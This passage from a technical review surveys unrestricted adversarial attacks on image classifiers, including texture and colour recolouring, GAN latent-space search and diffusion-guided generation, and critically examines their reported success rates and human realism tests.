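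3. **Add the adversarial loss.** The attack changes the pixels to minimise α · L_t + β · J, where J is the cross-entropy loss for the label "nautilus". The main experiments use α = 250 and β = 0.001. Unlike style transfer, tAdv has no term that preserves the content, because the search starts from the photograph itself.

4. **Stop early.** The search ends after 14 small steps. A stronger version runs up to three rounds of 14 steps and stops after any round in which the probability of the target class exceeds 0.9.

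Because the attack sets no limit on pixel changes, it relies heavily on stopping the search early to keep the result close to the original. If the search continued, the photograph would start to look like a piece of art.

### Recolouring through hints

Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack, cAdv, uses a network that Zhang and colleagues built to colour black-and-white photographs. The network takes the picture's lightness, a few dots of colour called hints, and a mask marking where the dots are. It returns the two colour channels of the LAB system, which stores lightness in a separate channel. Since the attack keeps the original lightness, it also keeps the edges and shading that make the object recognisable.

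An attacker could change the weights of the colouring network until the classifier gives the wrong label. This version of the attack was the easiest to optimise, but it produced unrealistic colours. Pictures took on a green tint when the target was "golf cart", and the grey road in one picture of a car turned blue when the target was "tench", a fish. Photographs of golf carts usually contain a lot of grass, so these tints suggest that classifiers associate certain colours with certain classes.

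The main version adjusts the hints and the mask and keeps the network fixed. The search stops when the classifier gives the target label and its confidence changes by no more than 0.05 from one step to the next. The colours come from a network that learned to colour real photographs, so they tend to be smooth and follow the outlines of objects.

The starting hints protect the parts of a picture that have an expected colour. A road is nearly always grey, whereas an umbrella can be any colour. To tell such parts apart, the program groups the photograph's colours into eight clusters. For each pixel, the colouring network gives a probability to every possible colour, and the entropy of these probabilities is low when one colour is much more likely than the rest. The attack takes 50 true-colour hints from the k clusters with the lowest average entropy. A larger k keeps the picture closer to the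 original but leaves the attacker less freedom to change it. Bhattad and colleagues preferred k = 4. Using 500 hints instead of 50 worked less well, because the search had trouble matching the true colours and fooling the classifier at the same time.

### Success against defences

Bhattad and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 with full access to each classifier, using correctly classified pictures from ten ImageNet classes. The texture attack produced the attacker's chosen label between 98.0% and 99.8% of the time, and the colour attack did so between 99.7% and 100% of the time.

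They then passed images made against ResNet-50 through several defences. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels or smooths the picture. They also showed the same images to an ordinary ResNet-152 and to an adversarially trained one. The table gives the percentage of images that still fooled the classifier:

| Attack on ResNet-50 | JPEG | 16 colour levels | 3 × 3 smoothing | Ordinary ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
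|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pixel attack | 12.7 | 28.6 | 21.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Smooth warp (Xiao and colleagues) | 17.6 | 22.5 | 23.5 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Colour, k = 1 | 52.3 | 47.8 | 50.5 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| Colour, k = 2 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 46.5 | 17.4 | 19.4 |
| Colour, k = 8 | 38.2 | 36.6 | 37.7 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| Texture, α = 250, one round | 32.9 | 62.8 | 38.9 | 10.9 | 2.1 |
| Texture, α = 1000, three rounds | 35.2 | 61.4 | 39.7 | 22.3 | 6.9 |

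The colour and texture attacks survived compression and squeezing much better than the pixel attack and the warp. The colour attack did best against JPEG, and the texture attack did best when the defence reduced the number of colour levels. With 32 levels instead of 16, 90% to 94% of the texture images still fooled the classifier. The pixel attack also reached 87%, so rounding to 32 levels is a weak defence.

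Against the adversarially trained ResNet-152, the success rate was at most 19.4% for any colour setting and 6.9% for any texture setting. Bhattad and colleagues made these images by attacking ResNet-50 and never ran either attack directly on the adversarially trained network. Most of the images also failed to fool the ordinary ResNet-152, so the low rates do not show that adversarial training stops the attacks.

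The last two columns show that adversarial training cut the success of the texture images by 69% to 81% across the four settings that Bhattad and colleagues tested. It slightly reduced the success of the colour images in two settings and slightly increased it in the other two. If the adversarial training used ordinary pixel attacks, as was usual, the texture images share something with pixel noise that the colour images do not.

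### The realism test

Bhattad and colleagues tested realism the same way as Xiao and colleagues, but showed each pair of pictures for three seconds instead of two. They used 200 altered images per attack and 598 workers, with at least ten workers judging each pair. The score is the share of trials in which workers picked the altered picture, and 0.5 is chance.

The reported scores are 0.476 for colour and 0.433 for texture. These are the scores of each attack's best setting (k = 8 for colour, α = 250 with one round for texture), although the paper calls them averages. The mean over all four settings is 0.453 for colour and 0.419 for texture. If workers either spotted the altered picture or guessed, they spotted it in about 5% of trials at a score of 0.476 and about 13% at 0.433.

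An attacker has to give up some realism to get the strongest attack. The colour setting that best survived JPEG compression, k = 1, scored 0.427 for realism, and the texture setting that was strongest against the ordinary ResNet-152 scored 0.406.

The scores also varied widely by class. In one texture setting, workers preferred the altered picture 58% of the time for the merganser, a duck, and 25% for the photocopier. Standard pixel attacks showed a similar pattern, so texture does not explain all of the variation. Workers judged only which picture looked real, not what it showed.

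### Does the texture attack change texture?

In Geirhos and colleagues' pictures, anyone can see the elephant skin on the cat. Bhattad and colleagues, by contrast, describe tAdv's changes as structured and high-frequency, meaning that they vary sharply between neighbouring pixels, "and yet imperceptible". An imperceptible change of texture is odd, and the description would also fit pixel noise.

With α = 250 and one round, the largest change to any value in a picture was 0.198 on average, about six times the limit of 8/255. But the ℓ2 distance, which Bhattad and colleagues apparently scale to the size of the picture, was 0.041, compared with 0.030 for a standard pixel attack. So a few values change a lot, while most change about as much as in an ordinary attack.

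One of the paper's arguments for the texture attack's realism compares it with a pixel attack whose limit was loosened until its largest change was 0.21. The pixel attack's realism score fell to 0.355, well below the texture attack's 0.433. But its ℓ2 distance was 0.118, nearly three times that of the texture attack, which weakens the argument. Workers may have noticed the pixel attack more easily because it changed the picture more, not because its changes lacked structure.

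We might also expect invisible changes, because the texture loss compares Gram matrices computed inside VGG-19. A search that can change a network's label to "nautilus" without visibly changing the image can probably change the network's Gram matrices just as invisibly. Starting near the target statistics and stopping after 14 steps both make this more likely.

One experiment supports the claim that changes in texture statistics cause the misclassification. With no adversarial loss (β = 0), the texture loss produced the chosen label on ResNet-50 in 99.6% of cases at α = 500, but in only 25% at α = 250. The paper gives the same results for β = 0.0001 at α = 500, 750 and 1000, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. If the result is right, it shows that moving one network's Gram matrices towards those of another class can fool a second network, but not that the surface looks any different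 to a person.

The texture images are not ordinary noise either. At 16 colour levels they succeeded twice as often as the pixel attack, and they survived JPEG compression more than twice as often, although their somewhat larger changes may explain part of this. The texture attack is probably best described as a pixel attack guided by texture statistics and kept close to the original image by early stopping. The versions that visibly change the texture, with a random source or a high α, also look less real. Settling whether the attack changes texture would require asking people if the surface in the altered picture seems to be made of a different material, which Bhattad and colleagues did not do.

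### Other rules for natural colour

The simplest colour attack, by Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), shifts the hue of every pixel by one random amount and the saturation by another. It tries up to 1,000 such shifts, stopping when the classifier's answer changes. Brightness stays constant to preserve the shapes, but the colours are otherwise unrestricted, so skin can turn green and grass purple. Like a rotation, the attack has very few numbers to adjust. That is enough to cause some error, but when Bhattad and colleagues tried to produce a specific wrong label with it on ImageNet, they succeeded in only 1.2% of attempts.

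Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, add rules for different parts of the picture. A segmentation network first divides the picture into regions such as "sky" or "wall". The attack then treats four kinds of region as sensitive, because people notice when their colours are wrong:

- People keep their original colours.
- Vegetation may shift only towards colours between green and yellow.
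- Sky and water may shift only towards colours between green and blue.

ColorFool can give any colour to the regions it does not protect, but it never changes the lightness. It draws random colour shifts within these rules, starting small and making them larger after each failed try, and needs only the classifier's predictions. On ImageNet it changed ResNet-50's prediction for 91.7% of pictures, and 59.2% of those images also fooled the weaker AlexNet. Hosseini and Poovendran's unrestrained shifts transferred better to AlexNet, at 76.9%, because they also recolour the regions that ColorFool protects.

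Shamsabadi and colleagues judged naturalness with NIMA, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a picture's quality. ColorFool's images for ResNet-50 scored 5.24, compared with 5.23 for the originals. They also tested a version without the region rules and found its colours unrealistic, yet it also scored 5.24. NIMA evidently cannot detect the unrealistic colours that the rules are meant to prevent, so its scores are weak evidence that ColorFool's images look natural.

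Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, argue that hand-written rules depend on their authors' intuition and restrict the attack too much. They take the permitted colours from real photographs instead. Their library holds 20 typical colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of region. For each region of the attacked picture, the program draws one distribution of the right kind and mixes them in proportion to the regions' areas. It then recolours the whole picture to match the mixture:

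x′ = T(x − μ) + μ′,

where x is a pixel's colour, μ and μ′ are the average colours of the original and of the mixture, and T is a 3 × 3 matrix. The program tries 50 mixtures, keeps the one that does most harm to a classifier the attacker has access to, and fine-tunes T by at most 0.2 per entry. It repeats all this ten times and keeps the best result. Since one matrix recolours every pixel, the picture as a whole takes on a plausible range of colours, but nothing guarantees that the sky ends up with the colours of a sky.

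Yuan and colleagues compared the attacks with images made against ResNet-18. The table gives error rates in per cent and NIMA's score for technical quality:

| Attack | VGG-19 | Vision transformer (ViT-S) | NIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 13.3 | 5.03 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 46.9 | 44.5 | 4.92 |
| cAdv | 40.8 | 34.4 | 4.72 |
| ColorFool | 27.8 | 35.5 | 4.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 72.1 | 53.0 | 4.94 |

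The error rates include pictures that the classifiers got wrong without any attack. Natural Color Fool transfers best by a wide margin. The NIMA scores are weak evidence of whether its colours look natural, because cAdv scores worst of the five even though it came close to passing with human judges, and the crude hue shift scores about as well as ColorFool.

Yuan and colleagues also report that some defences seem to make their attack stronger. JPEG compression, for example, raised VGG-19's error rate from 57.7% to 62.6% on images made to fool Inception-v3. But it also raised the error rate on unaltered images from 11.4% to 17.4%, so it probably just made the images harder to classify.

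According to Yuan and colleagues, AdvCam (Duan and colleagues, 2020) hides the adversarial change in a style transfer, for example by making a traffic sign look rusty. The rust can be obvious, because the picture only has to look like an aged sign, not like the original photograph. This allows much more change than a test in which people compare the two pictures side by side, and it suits a setting where passers-by have never seen the original.

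## Images generated with no original photograph

All the attacks described so far start from something that already has a label, either a photograph or a three-dimensional model. An attacker with an image generator can instead ask it for a handwritten 3 or a hamster, then search its possible outputs for one that the classifier gets wrong. Song and colleagues did this in 2018 with a generative adversarial network, the leading kind of image generator at the time. Most newer attacks use diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step.

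### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks with opposite training goals. The generator g turns a latent code z, a list of random numbers, into an image g(z). The discriminator d gives a score to any image. Training raises the discriminator's scores for real images and lowers them for generated ones, while it adjusts the generator to make images that score higher. In the version that Song and colleagues used, the discriminator's training maximises

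E[ d(x) ] − E[ d(g(z)) ],

averaged over real images x and random codes z. A penalty keeps the slope of d close to 1, so the score changes gradually between unrealistic and realistic images and the generator has a useful gradient to follow. After training, every new code gives a new image. Similar codes usually give similar images, so an attacker can search by moving z in small steps.

A plain GAN offers no control over what the image shows. The auxiliary classifier GAN, or AC-GAN, adds a second input, the requested class y, and a third network c that estimates the probability c(y | x) that image x belongs to class y. The generator's training now maximises

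E[ d(g(z, y)) + log c(y | g(z, y)) ].

The first term favours images that look real, and the second favours images that the auxiliary classifier assigns to the requested class.

### Searching the latent space

Song and colleagues wanted an image that shows one class, y_source, but that the classifier f labels as another, y_target. They kept the generator fixed and searched for the code z that minimises L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights:

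- L₀ = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source)). This term falls as the attacked classifier gives more probability to the wrong label.
- L₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0). This term keeps z close to a random starting code z⁰, where m is the length of the code. Each number can move by ε at no cost. If ε is 0.1, a number that starts at 0.50 can move to 0.58 for free, while a move to 0.80 adds 0.2/m.
- L₂ = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source)). This term falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident that the image shows the requested class.

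Without L₁, the search might end at the same image every time for a given class. L₂ replaces human judgement during the search, which works only if the auxiliary classifier and the attacked classifier make different mistakes. Song and colleagues assumed that the two classifiers' errors are largely unrelated, but both learned from many of the same images, so they may share some errors.

An optional extra step adds a little pixel noise to the generated image:

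g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the noise can change each pixel value by at most ε_attack. The search adjusts z and the noise variables τ together. The standard pixel attack is nearly a special case of this formula. If the "generator" only looks up the z-th test photograph of a class, and a very large λ₁ keeps z fixed, the search can change only the noise.

Song and colleagues explain the attack's success by applying the near-linearity argument to the numbers in the code instead of the pixels.

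### The label check on generated digits

Five online workers labelled each of Song and colleagues' images with a class, or with "N/A" if it did not look legitimate or fitted no class. The majority vote became the true label. On real MNIST digits, this vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

Their first targets were two certified MNIST classifiers, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. For each digit they made 1,000 images that fooled the classifier, without added noise. The table gives the percentage that workers recognised as the requested digit:

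| Requested digit | Raghunathan and colleagues | Kolter and Wong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| 6 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| 7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| 8 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| 9 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| All digits | 86.6 | 88.8 |

About half of the supposed attacks for the digit 1 were not valid attacks, a much worse result than for the other digits. One possible reason is that a 1 is a single stroke, so there are few ways to vary it before it starts to look like a 7 or a smudge. The average of nearly 90% includes this digit.

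Unlike the success rates of pixel attacks, these percentages measure how often the generator produced the digit that Song and colleagues had asked for, because every image in the test had already fooled the classifier. They don't measure how hard the images were to find. Kolter and Wong's classifier has a much stronger certificate, which guarantees that pixel changes of up to 0.1 can fool it on at most 5.8% of images, compared with 35.0% for the other classifier. Yet its rate in the table is slightly higher. The results don't contradict either certificate, because the certificates cover only small changes to given images.

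Song and colleagues also tested how real their generated digits looked. They loosened the pixel limit of a standard attack to 0.31 for one classifier and 0.2 for the other, until it succeeded about as often as their own attack. Workers then saw an attack image beside a real digit and tried to pick out the fake. For the two classifiers, they identified the pixel attack's images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, but the generated ones 76.8% and 78.2% of the time.

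### Adversarially trained classifiers and transfer

The second set of targets consisted of adversarially trained networks on three datasets: MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces, which the classifier sorted into male and female). The attack was now targeted, with 100 images for every pair of requested class and wrong label. An image counted only if workers agreed that it showed the requested class. Success rates, in per cent:

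| Dataset | Standard pixel attack | Generated, no noise | Generated, with noise | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 0.3 |
| SVHN | 59.9 | 84.2 | 91.6 | 0.03 |
| CelebA | 20.5 | 91.1 | 86.7 | 0.03 |

The columns are not directly comparable because the pixel attacks could target any wrong label but had to stay close to a photograph. The results still show that learning to resist pixel noise gave the networks little protection against generated images.

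To test transfer, Song and colleagues took the images made against the MNIST network, removed those that had failed the label check, and showed the rest to other classifiers. The table gives error rates in per cent:

| Classifier | Ordinary digits | Generated, no noise | Generated, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, ordinary training | 0.5 | 4.9 | 21.7 |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 0.7 | 7.3 | 26.2 |
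| ResNet, adversarial training | 0.6 | 6.3 | 15.1 |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 4.2 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Kolter and Wong | 1.8 | 15.7 | 37.0 |

Without added noise, the images transferred poorly. Two networks trained without any special defence classified more than 92% of them correctly, so most of the images exploited quirks of one network rather than being hard for classifiers in general. Adding noise improved transfer to four of the five networks, but the noise limit of 0.3 is three times the certified radius, so this part of the result looks more like a strong pixel attack on top of a generated image.

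Song and colleagues trained the generator on all the available images, including the test images, because they reasoned that an attacker may have access to a large collection. The classifiers saw only the training images. Some generated digits could therefore be near-copies of test digits that the classifier already got wrong. Such copies cannot explain most of the result, because Kolter and Wong's network mislabels fewer than 200 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits and the attack produced 10,000 images against it. But the set-up makes the attack look somewhat stronger than one by an outsider with separate data.

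### Retraining the generator

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, changed the generator's weights instead of searching for a code. After this fine-tuning, almost any random code gives an attack image. They start with a GAN that already makes realistic images and add a second goal to its training. For an attack that accepts any wrong label, the new loss is

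l = f(x)_y − max over c ≠ y of f(x)_c,

which is the score of the requested class minus the highest score among the others. It becomes negative once the classifier is wrong.

Making images realistic conflicts with making them fool the classifier. When Dunn and colleagues trained a new generator on both goals at once, the gradients for the two came to point in nearly opposite directions. Starting with a trained generator reduced the conflict, and two further changes helped. The first passes each loss through a function s, where s(l) = 2 + l for positive l and 1 + eˡ otherwise, and multiplies the results. Lowering a loss from 3 to 2 reduces its factor from 5 to 4, but lowering it from −3 to −4 reduces the factor only from 1.05 to 1.02, so training has little incentive to make an image that already fools the classifier fool it more strongly. The second change uses this combined loss in only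 a fraction of the training steps and trains for realism alone in the rest. Raising the fraction produces more images that fool the classifier, and lowering it produces more realistic ones.

Dunn and colleagues tested their generated images on MNIST. Workers recognised the requested digit in 80% of the images that fooled Kolter and Wong's classifier, and in 90% of those that fooled an undefended network. In the realism test, each worker tried to pick out the one generated image among ten. They missed it 50% of the time, while random guessing would miss it 90% of the time. When shown one real and one generated image, workers mistook the generated one for the real one 24% of the time, against 21.8% for Song and colleagues' images, so neither method produced very realistic digits.

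The two attacks differ most in how they respond to adversarial training. Training a classifier on the outputs of Song and colleagues' attack quickly stopped it, because the attack's generator never changes and the classifier can learn the space it covers. Dunn and colleagues then let their generator adapt. In each round they fine-tuned it against the current classifier, added 80,000 new attack images to the training data, and trained the classifier until it classified nearly all of them correctly. In the next round the generator again learned to fool the classifier more than 80% of the time, and it was still doing so after 30 rounds. However, Dunn and colleagues checked labels on images made to attack other classifiers, so it is unclear how many of these later images still showed the requested digit. Any that did not would also have entered the classifier's training data with the wrong label.

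The method scales to ImageNet because it works with any existing GAN. Dunn and colleagues used BigGAN, a large generator for ImageNet classes. After 40 training steps, the classifier mislabelled more than 99% of its images. When the attack aimed for one chosen label, it took about 100 steps to reach a success rate of just over 10%. But the pictures got much worse. Their Inception Score, an automatic measure of quality and variety, typically fell from 70 to about 12, the score of the best generators of mid-2017. Dunn and colleagues did not check the labels of the ImageNet images, and given the drop in quality, many of the 99% may not be recognisable pictures of the requested class.

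### Style and noise as separate controls

*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* criticises Song and colleagues' search because a small change in z can alter the whole picture and sometimes make it unrealistic. Its attack uses StyleGAN, a generator that separates the large features of an image from its fine detail. An eight-layer network turns z into an intermediate code, which sets the style variables at every layer of the generator. Separate noise variables add random detail. In bedroom images, the style variables in the top layers control the camera's viewpoint, those in the middle layers the furniture, and those in the bottom layers the colours and materials.

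The attack starts from the style variables **y** and noise variables **η** of an ordinary generated image and changes them step by step:

**y** ← **y** − ε · sign(∇ J), **η** ← **η** − δ · sign(∇ J).

J is the classifier's loss for the label the attacker wants, and each gradient is taken with respect to the variable being updated. If the attacker will accept any wrong label, the attack targets the one with the lowest predicted probability. Usually 2 to 10 steps were enough, or 3 to 15 when the attacker chose a specific label.

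The attacker can choose what kind of change to make. Changing the noise variables gave images that looked almost the same and generally fooled the classifier more easily than changing the style variables, which altered colours and poses and even added or removed objects. Adding or removing an object may well change the true label too, though this matters less for a scene such as a bedroom than for a picture whose label names the object. The attacker can also start from a real photograph by first searching for the variables that reproduce it.

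### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns an image into noise. The process mixes an image x₀ with random Gaussian noise ε over many steps, so that after step t it has become

xₜ = √āₜ · x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · ε.

āₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, when almost nothing of the image remains. When āₜ is 0.25, for example, each pixel in xₜ is half its original value plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.87.

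A network learns to predict the noise ε in xₜ by minimising the mean squared error. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise, uses the network's prediction to make a slightly cleaner version, and adds a small amount of fresh noise of standard deviation σₜ. It repeats these steps until a clean image remains. Dai and colleagues, whose attack the next part describes, attribute diffusion models' popularity to better images, more stable training and better coverage of the variety in real data.

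The program also has to control what the image shows. In classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced, a separate classifier looks at the partly denoised image and supplies the gradient of log p(y | xₜ), which shifts every step towards class y. Classifier-free guidance needs no separate classifier. The network learns to predict the noise both with and without a class label, and the program exaggerates the difference:

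(1 + w) · ε(xₜ, y) − w · ε(xₜ),

where w sets how strongly the label steers the image.

### Adversarial guidance

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, use both kinds of guidance at once, with two different classes. Classifier-free guidance steers the image towards the class it should show, y. After each denoising step, the attack adds a small push towards a wrong label y_a, using the gradient of the classifier under attack:

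x*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + σₜ² · s · ∇ log p_f(y_a | xₜ₋₁).

Here p_f is the probability that the attacked classifier gives, and s sets the strength of the push. If σₜ is 0.1, s is 0.7 and the gradient for some value is 2, that value moves by 0.014.

The factor σₜ² comes from Bayes' theorem. Without an attack, the next version of the image follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σₜ². Requiring the classifier to answer y_a multiplies this distribution by p_f(y_a | x). Near μ, the logarithm of that probability is roughly a straight line with slope g, its gradient, so the logarithm of the product is, up to a constant,

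−(x − μ)² / (2σₜ²) + g · (x − μ).

Completing the square gives −(x − μ − σₜ²g)² / (2σₜ²) plus a constant. The result is still a normal distribution with the same variance, but its mean has shifted by σₜ²g. The scale s makes that shift larger or smaller.

The attack also adjusts the starting noise. After generating an image, the program computes the gradient of log p_f(y_a | x₀) on the clean result, adds a multiple of it to the initial noise, and generates the image again. This helps because the classifier was trained only on clean images, so its gradients are of little use in the early, noisy steps. Dai and colleagues repeat the cycle five times on ImageNet. The attack does not require retraining the diffusion model.

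The adversarial push uses the same formula as classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol used to make images that really show the requested class. The formula therefore does not guarantee that a push towards "goldfish" will change only the classifier's answer and not the object in the image. A real change of class is less likely because every step also steers the diffusion model towards the intended class y, and because each push is small. When the push scale s was large, the images became unrealistic.

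Dai and colleagues recognise this risk and use the name "flipped-label" for images that show the attacker's target class instead of the requested one. They report that GAN attacks often produce such images and that theirs rarely do. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as the classifier, they measured these success rates in per cent:

| Attack | Undefended | Protected by DiffPure | Adversarially trained |
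|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, limit 8/255 | 95.1 | 22.2 | 56.2 |
| Song and colleagues' method with BigGAN | 96.8 | 40.1 | 81.5 |
| AdvDiff, chosen wrong label | 99.8 | 41.6 | 92.4 |
| AdvDiff, any wrong label | 99.5 | 75.2 | 94.5 |

DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to an incoming image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which also removes much adversarial pixel noise. It is less effective against these synthesised images because they already come from a diffusion model, so there is less to correct.

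No one labelled these images. Dai and colleagues measured quality with automatic scores that compare generated images with real ones. One of them, FID, is lower for better images, and the attack raised it from 12.3 to 16.2 for a chosen label and to 22.8 for any wrong label. Such scores can detect blurred or distorted pictures, but a sharp, natural picture of the wrong class might also score well, so they cannot rule out that the attack changed the true class of some images. Adversarially trained networks also mislabel many ordinary photographs, and they may mislabel many ordinary generated images too. Part of the 92% for the adversarially trained network may therefore be due to its normal error rate.

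The attack transferred to other classifiers more often when it aimed for any wrong label than when it aimed for a chosen one. Images made against ResNet-50 with a chosen wrong label fooled Inception-v3 14.9% of the time and a vision transformer 17.8% of the time. With any wrong label allowed, the rates were 42.7% and 36.0%.

### Diffusion attacks with an optional photograph

Two other attacks of this type can generate an image with or without a reference photograph, and their headline scores mostly come from using one. *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) follows each denoising step with a short pixel attack on the partly denoised image. The attack's ℓ2 limit is smaller than the noise at that step, and later denoising steps smooth away the conspicuous parts of the attack. With a reference photograph, the method also finds the region that matters most to the classifier and keeps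 it close to the photograph.

Chen and colleagues tested the version without a photograph on CelebA faces, against the same adversarially trained classifier that Song and colleagues had attacked. They report a success rate of 99.1%, an FID of 8.4 and a time of 13 seconds per image, compared with 91.1%, 15.6 and 24 seconds for the AC-GAN. The 91.1% is identical to Song and colleagues' result, which counted only faces that had passed the label check. Chen and colleagues describe no such check for the 99.1% in their main text, so the comparison may be between a checked rate and an unchecked one. The near-total success they report on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comes from altering existing photographs.

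*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) uses the same formula as Dai and colleagues for the push at each step and corrects the starting noise in a similar way. It can also blend in a reference photograph at every step, using a map of the regions that most affect the classifier's answer. The ImageNet results appear to be for the version with a photograph, because the test used 1,000 validation photographs and three of the four quality scores compare an attack image with another image.

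The generated images, made to fool ResNet-50, succeeded 97.6% of the time and fooled nine other classifiers 51.2% of the time on average. The rates were 40.1% for a vision transformer and 46.9% for ConvNeXt, a 2022 model and the newest of the ten. All ten learned from images with class labels, so the results give little indication of how well the attack would work on models trained on captioned pictures.

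Transfer rates can depend heavily on the set-up, as Huang and Tang's comparison with AdvDiff shows. In their tests, AdvDiff's images transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 47.2% of the time and to a vision transformer 40.4% of the time. Dai and colleagues reported 14.9% and 17.8% for the version that aims for a chosen label. The two teams probably ran different versions of the attack or counted success differently, since the higher figures are close to Dai and colleagues' results for any wrong label. ScoreAdv's average lead over AdvDiff, 1.5 points when both attack ResNet-50, is much smaller than these differences.

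*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists eighteen papers that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers. Besides those above, it describes an attack by Collins and colleagues that targets the region where the true class and the wrong class meet, so that the images resemble naturally occurring mistakes.

### Searching over text prompts

Text-to-image models take a description instead of a class name, which gives the attacker another input to change. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The embeddings guide every denoising step. An attacker with access to the model's internals can change an embedding directly, even to values that match no real word.

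The attack in *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) starts from a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a hamster" and optimises the embedding of the class word until the generated image misleads a classifier. This gives the search a lot of freedom, but it changes the word that is supposed to guarantee the image's label. If the embedding of "hamster" moves far enough, the prompt may no longer describe a hamster.

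*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) keeps the class word and adds one token after it, as in "A photo of a [class][x]". The embedding of x starts at zero, and each of its values must stay between −2.5 and 2.5. The search fixes the starting noise and repeatedly moves the embedding in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, using random step lengths to help escape poor local solutions. The aim is to find prompts for which the image generator fails to produce what the text asks for, not to fool a classifier. If one added token can cause these failures, a search for images that fool a classifier could find the same failures and count them as successes.

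### An attack without an original

Without an original photograph, there is no distance to limit. The closest substitute is the image the generator would have made from the same code without the attack. In Song and colleagues' method, this is the image from the starting code z⁰, and the L₁ term keeps the attack near it. AT-GAN, by Wang and colleagues (2019), fine-tunes a generator and penalises the difference between its new and old outputs for each code. Dunn and colleagues object that this ties the attack to the old images and makes it less able to get around defences.

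A limit on changes to the latent code z is also a poor guide to what people see, since a small step in z can change the picture completely. The unattacked image has no confirmed label either, because nobody has looked at it. Distance can still help show whether the generator has merely copied its training data. Dunn and colleagues measured the distance from ten of their generated digits, chosen because they looked much like training digits, to the nearest training image. The typical ℓ∞ distance was 0.84, about eight times the radius covered by the certificates, so these were not slightly altered copies.

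A generated image is labelled with the class the attacker requested. If the attacker asked for a 3 and the classifier answers 5, the attack counts as a success, but the error could be the classifier's or the generator's. Song and colleagues argue, under strong assumptions, that it is more likely to be the classifier's. The probability depends on how often each of them fails. Suppose the generator draws the wrong digit in 1% of its images and the classifier labels those digits correctly. If the classifier also mislabels 4% of the correct images, about 80% of the disagreements are real mistakes by the classifier. That share falls as the classifier improves, to about a third if it mislabels only 0.5%.

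Dunn and colleagues measured this share on MNIST. With an ordinary generator, workers recognised the requested digit in only 66% of the images that the classifier got "wrong". Fine-tuning the generator raised the share to 80%, because it produced many more images that fooled the classifier while still showing the right digit. MNIST is an easy case, with ten clear classes and generators that draw them well. The share could be much lower on ImageNet, where a generator must tell apart 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog. Neither Dunn and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues report a label check for their ImageNet results.

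Researchers also disagree about which generated images should count as attacks. Song and colleagues' definition covers only images that look realistic to people, while Dunn and colleagues accept any image with a recognisable class, however artificial it looks. If workers easily identify a generated digit as fake but all read it as a 4, it is an attack under Dunn and colleagues' rule and a doubtful case under Song and colleagues'. The choice makes a large difference, since workers identified more than three-quarters of Song and colleagues' digits as fake.

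## Photographs rebuilt through a generative model

An attacker can also start with a real photograph, find a latent code from which an image generator rebuilds it, change the code and generate a new image. Every pixel of the new image comes from the generator, but the original photograph still supplies a label and a reference for comparison.

In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2018), Zhao, Dua and Singh trained a GAN and then an inverter, a second network that estimates the code that would produce a given image. The attack samples random codes near the estimate, generates an image from each and runs the classifier on them. If none changes the classifier's answer, the attack samples codes further away. It keeps the nearest code that works and needs only the classifier's outputs. The attack relies heavily on the inverter, because if the estimated code generates a slightly different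 church from the one in the photograph, the search starts from the wrong picture.

### Finding the code of a photograph

Newer attacks mostly replace the GAN with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. It works on a compressed version of the picture, z₀, which a separate network turns back into pixels at the end. The code for a picture is the noise z_T from which denoising starts.

Ordinary denoising adds fresh random noise at every step, so the same starting noise can lead to different pictures. A variant called DDIM leaves the fresh noise out, and each starting noise then always leads to the same picture. One step estimates the clean picture and puts back a smaller amount of the predicted noise ε:

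zₜ₋₁ = √āₜ₋₁ · (zₜ − √(1 − āₜ) · ε(zₜ)) / √āₜ + √(1 − āₜ₋₁) · ε(zₜ).

DDIM inversion runs this formula backwards, from the photograph to the noise. To recover zₜ exactly, the program would need the network's prediction at zₜ, but zₜ is not yet known. It uses the prediction at zₜ₋₁ instead, assuming that the two are almost equal when the steps are small.

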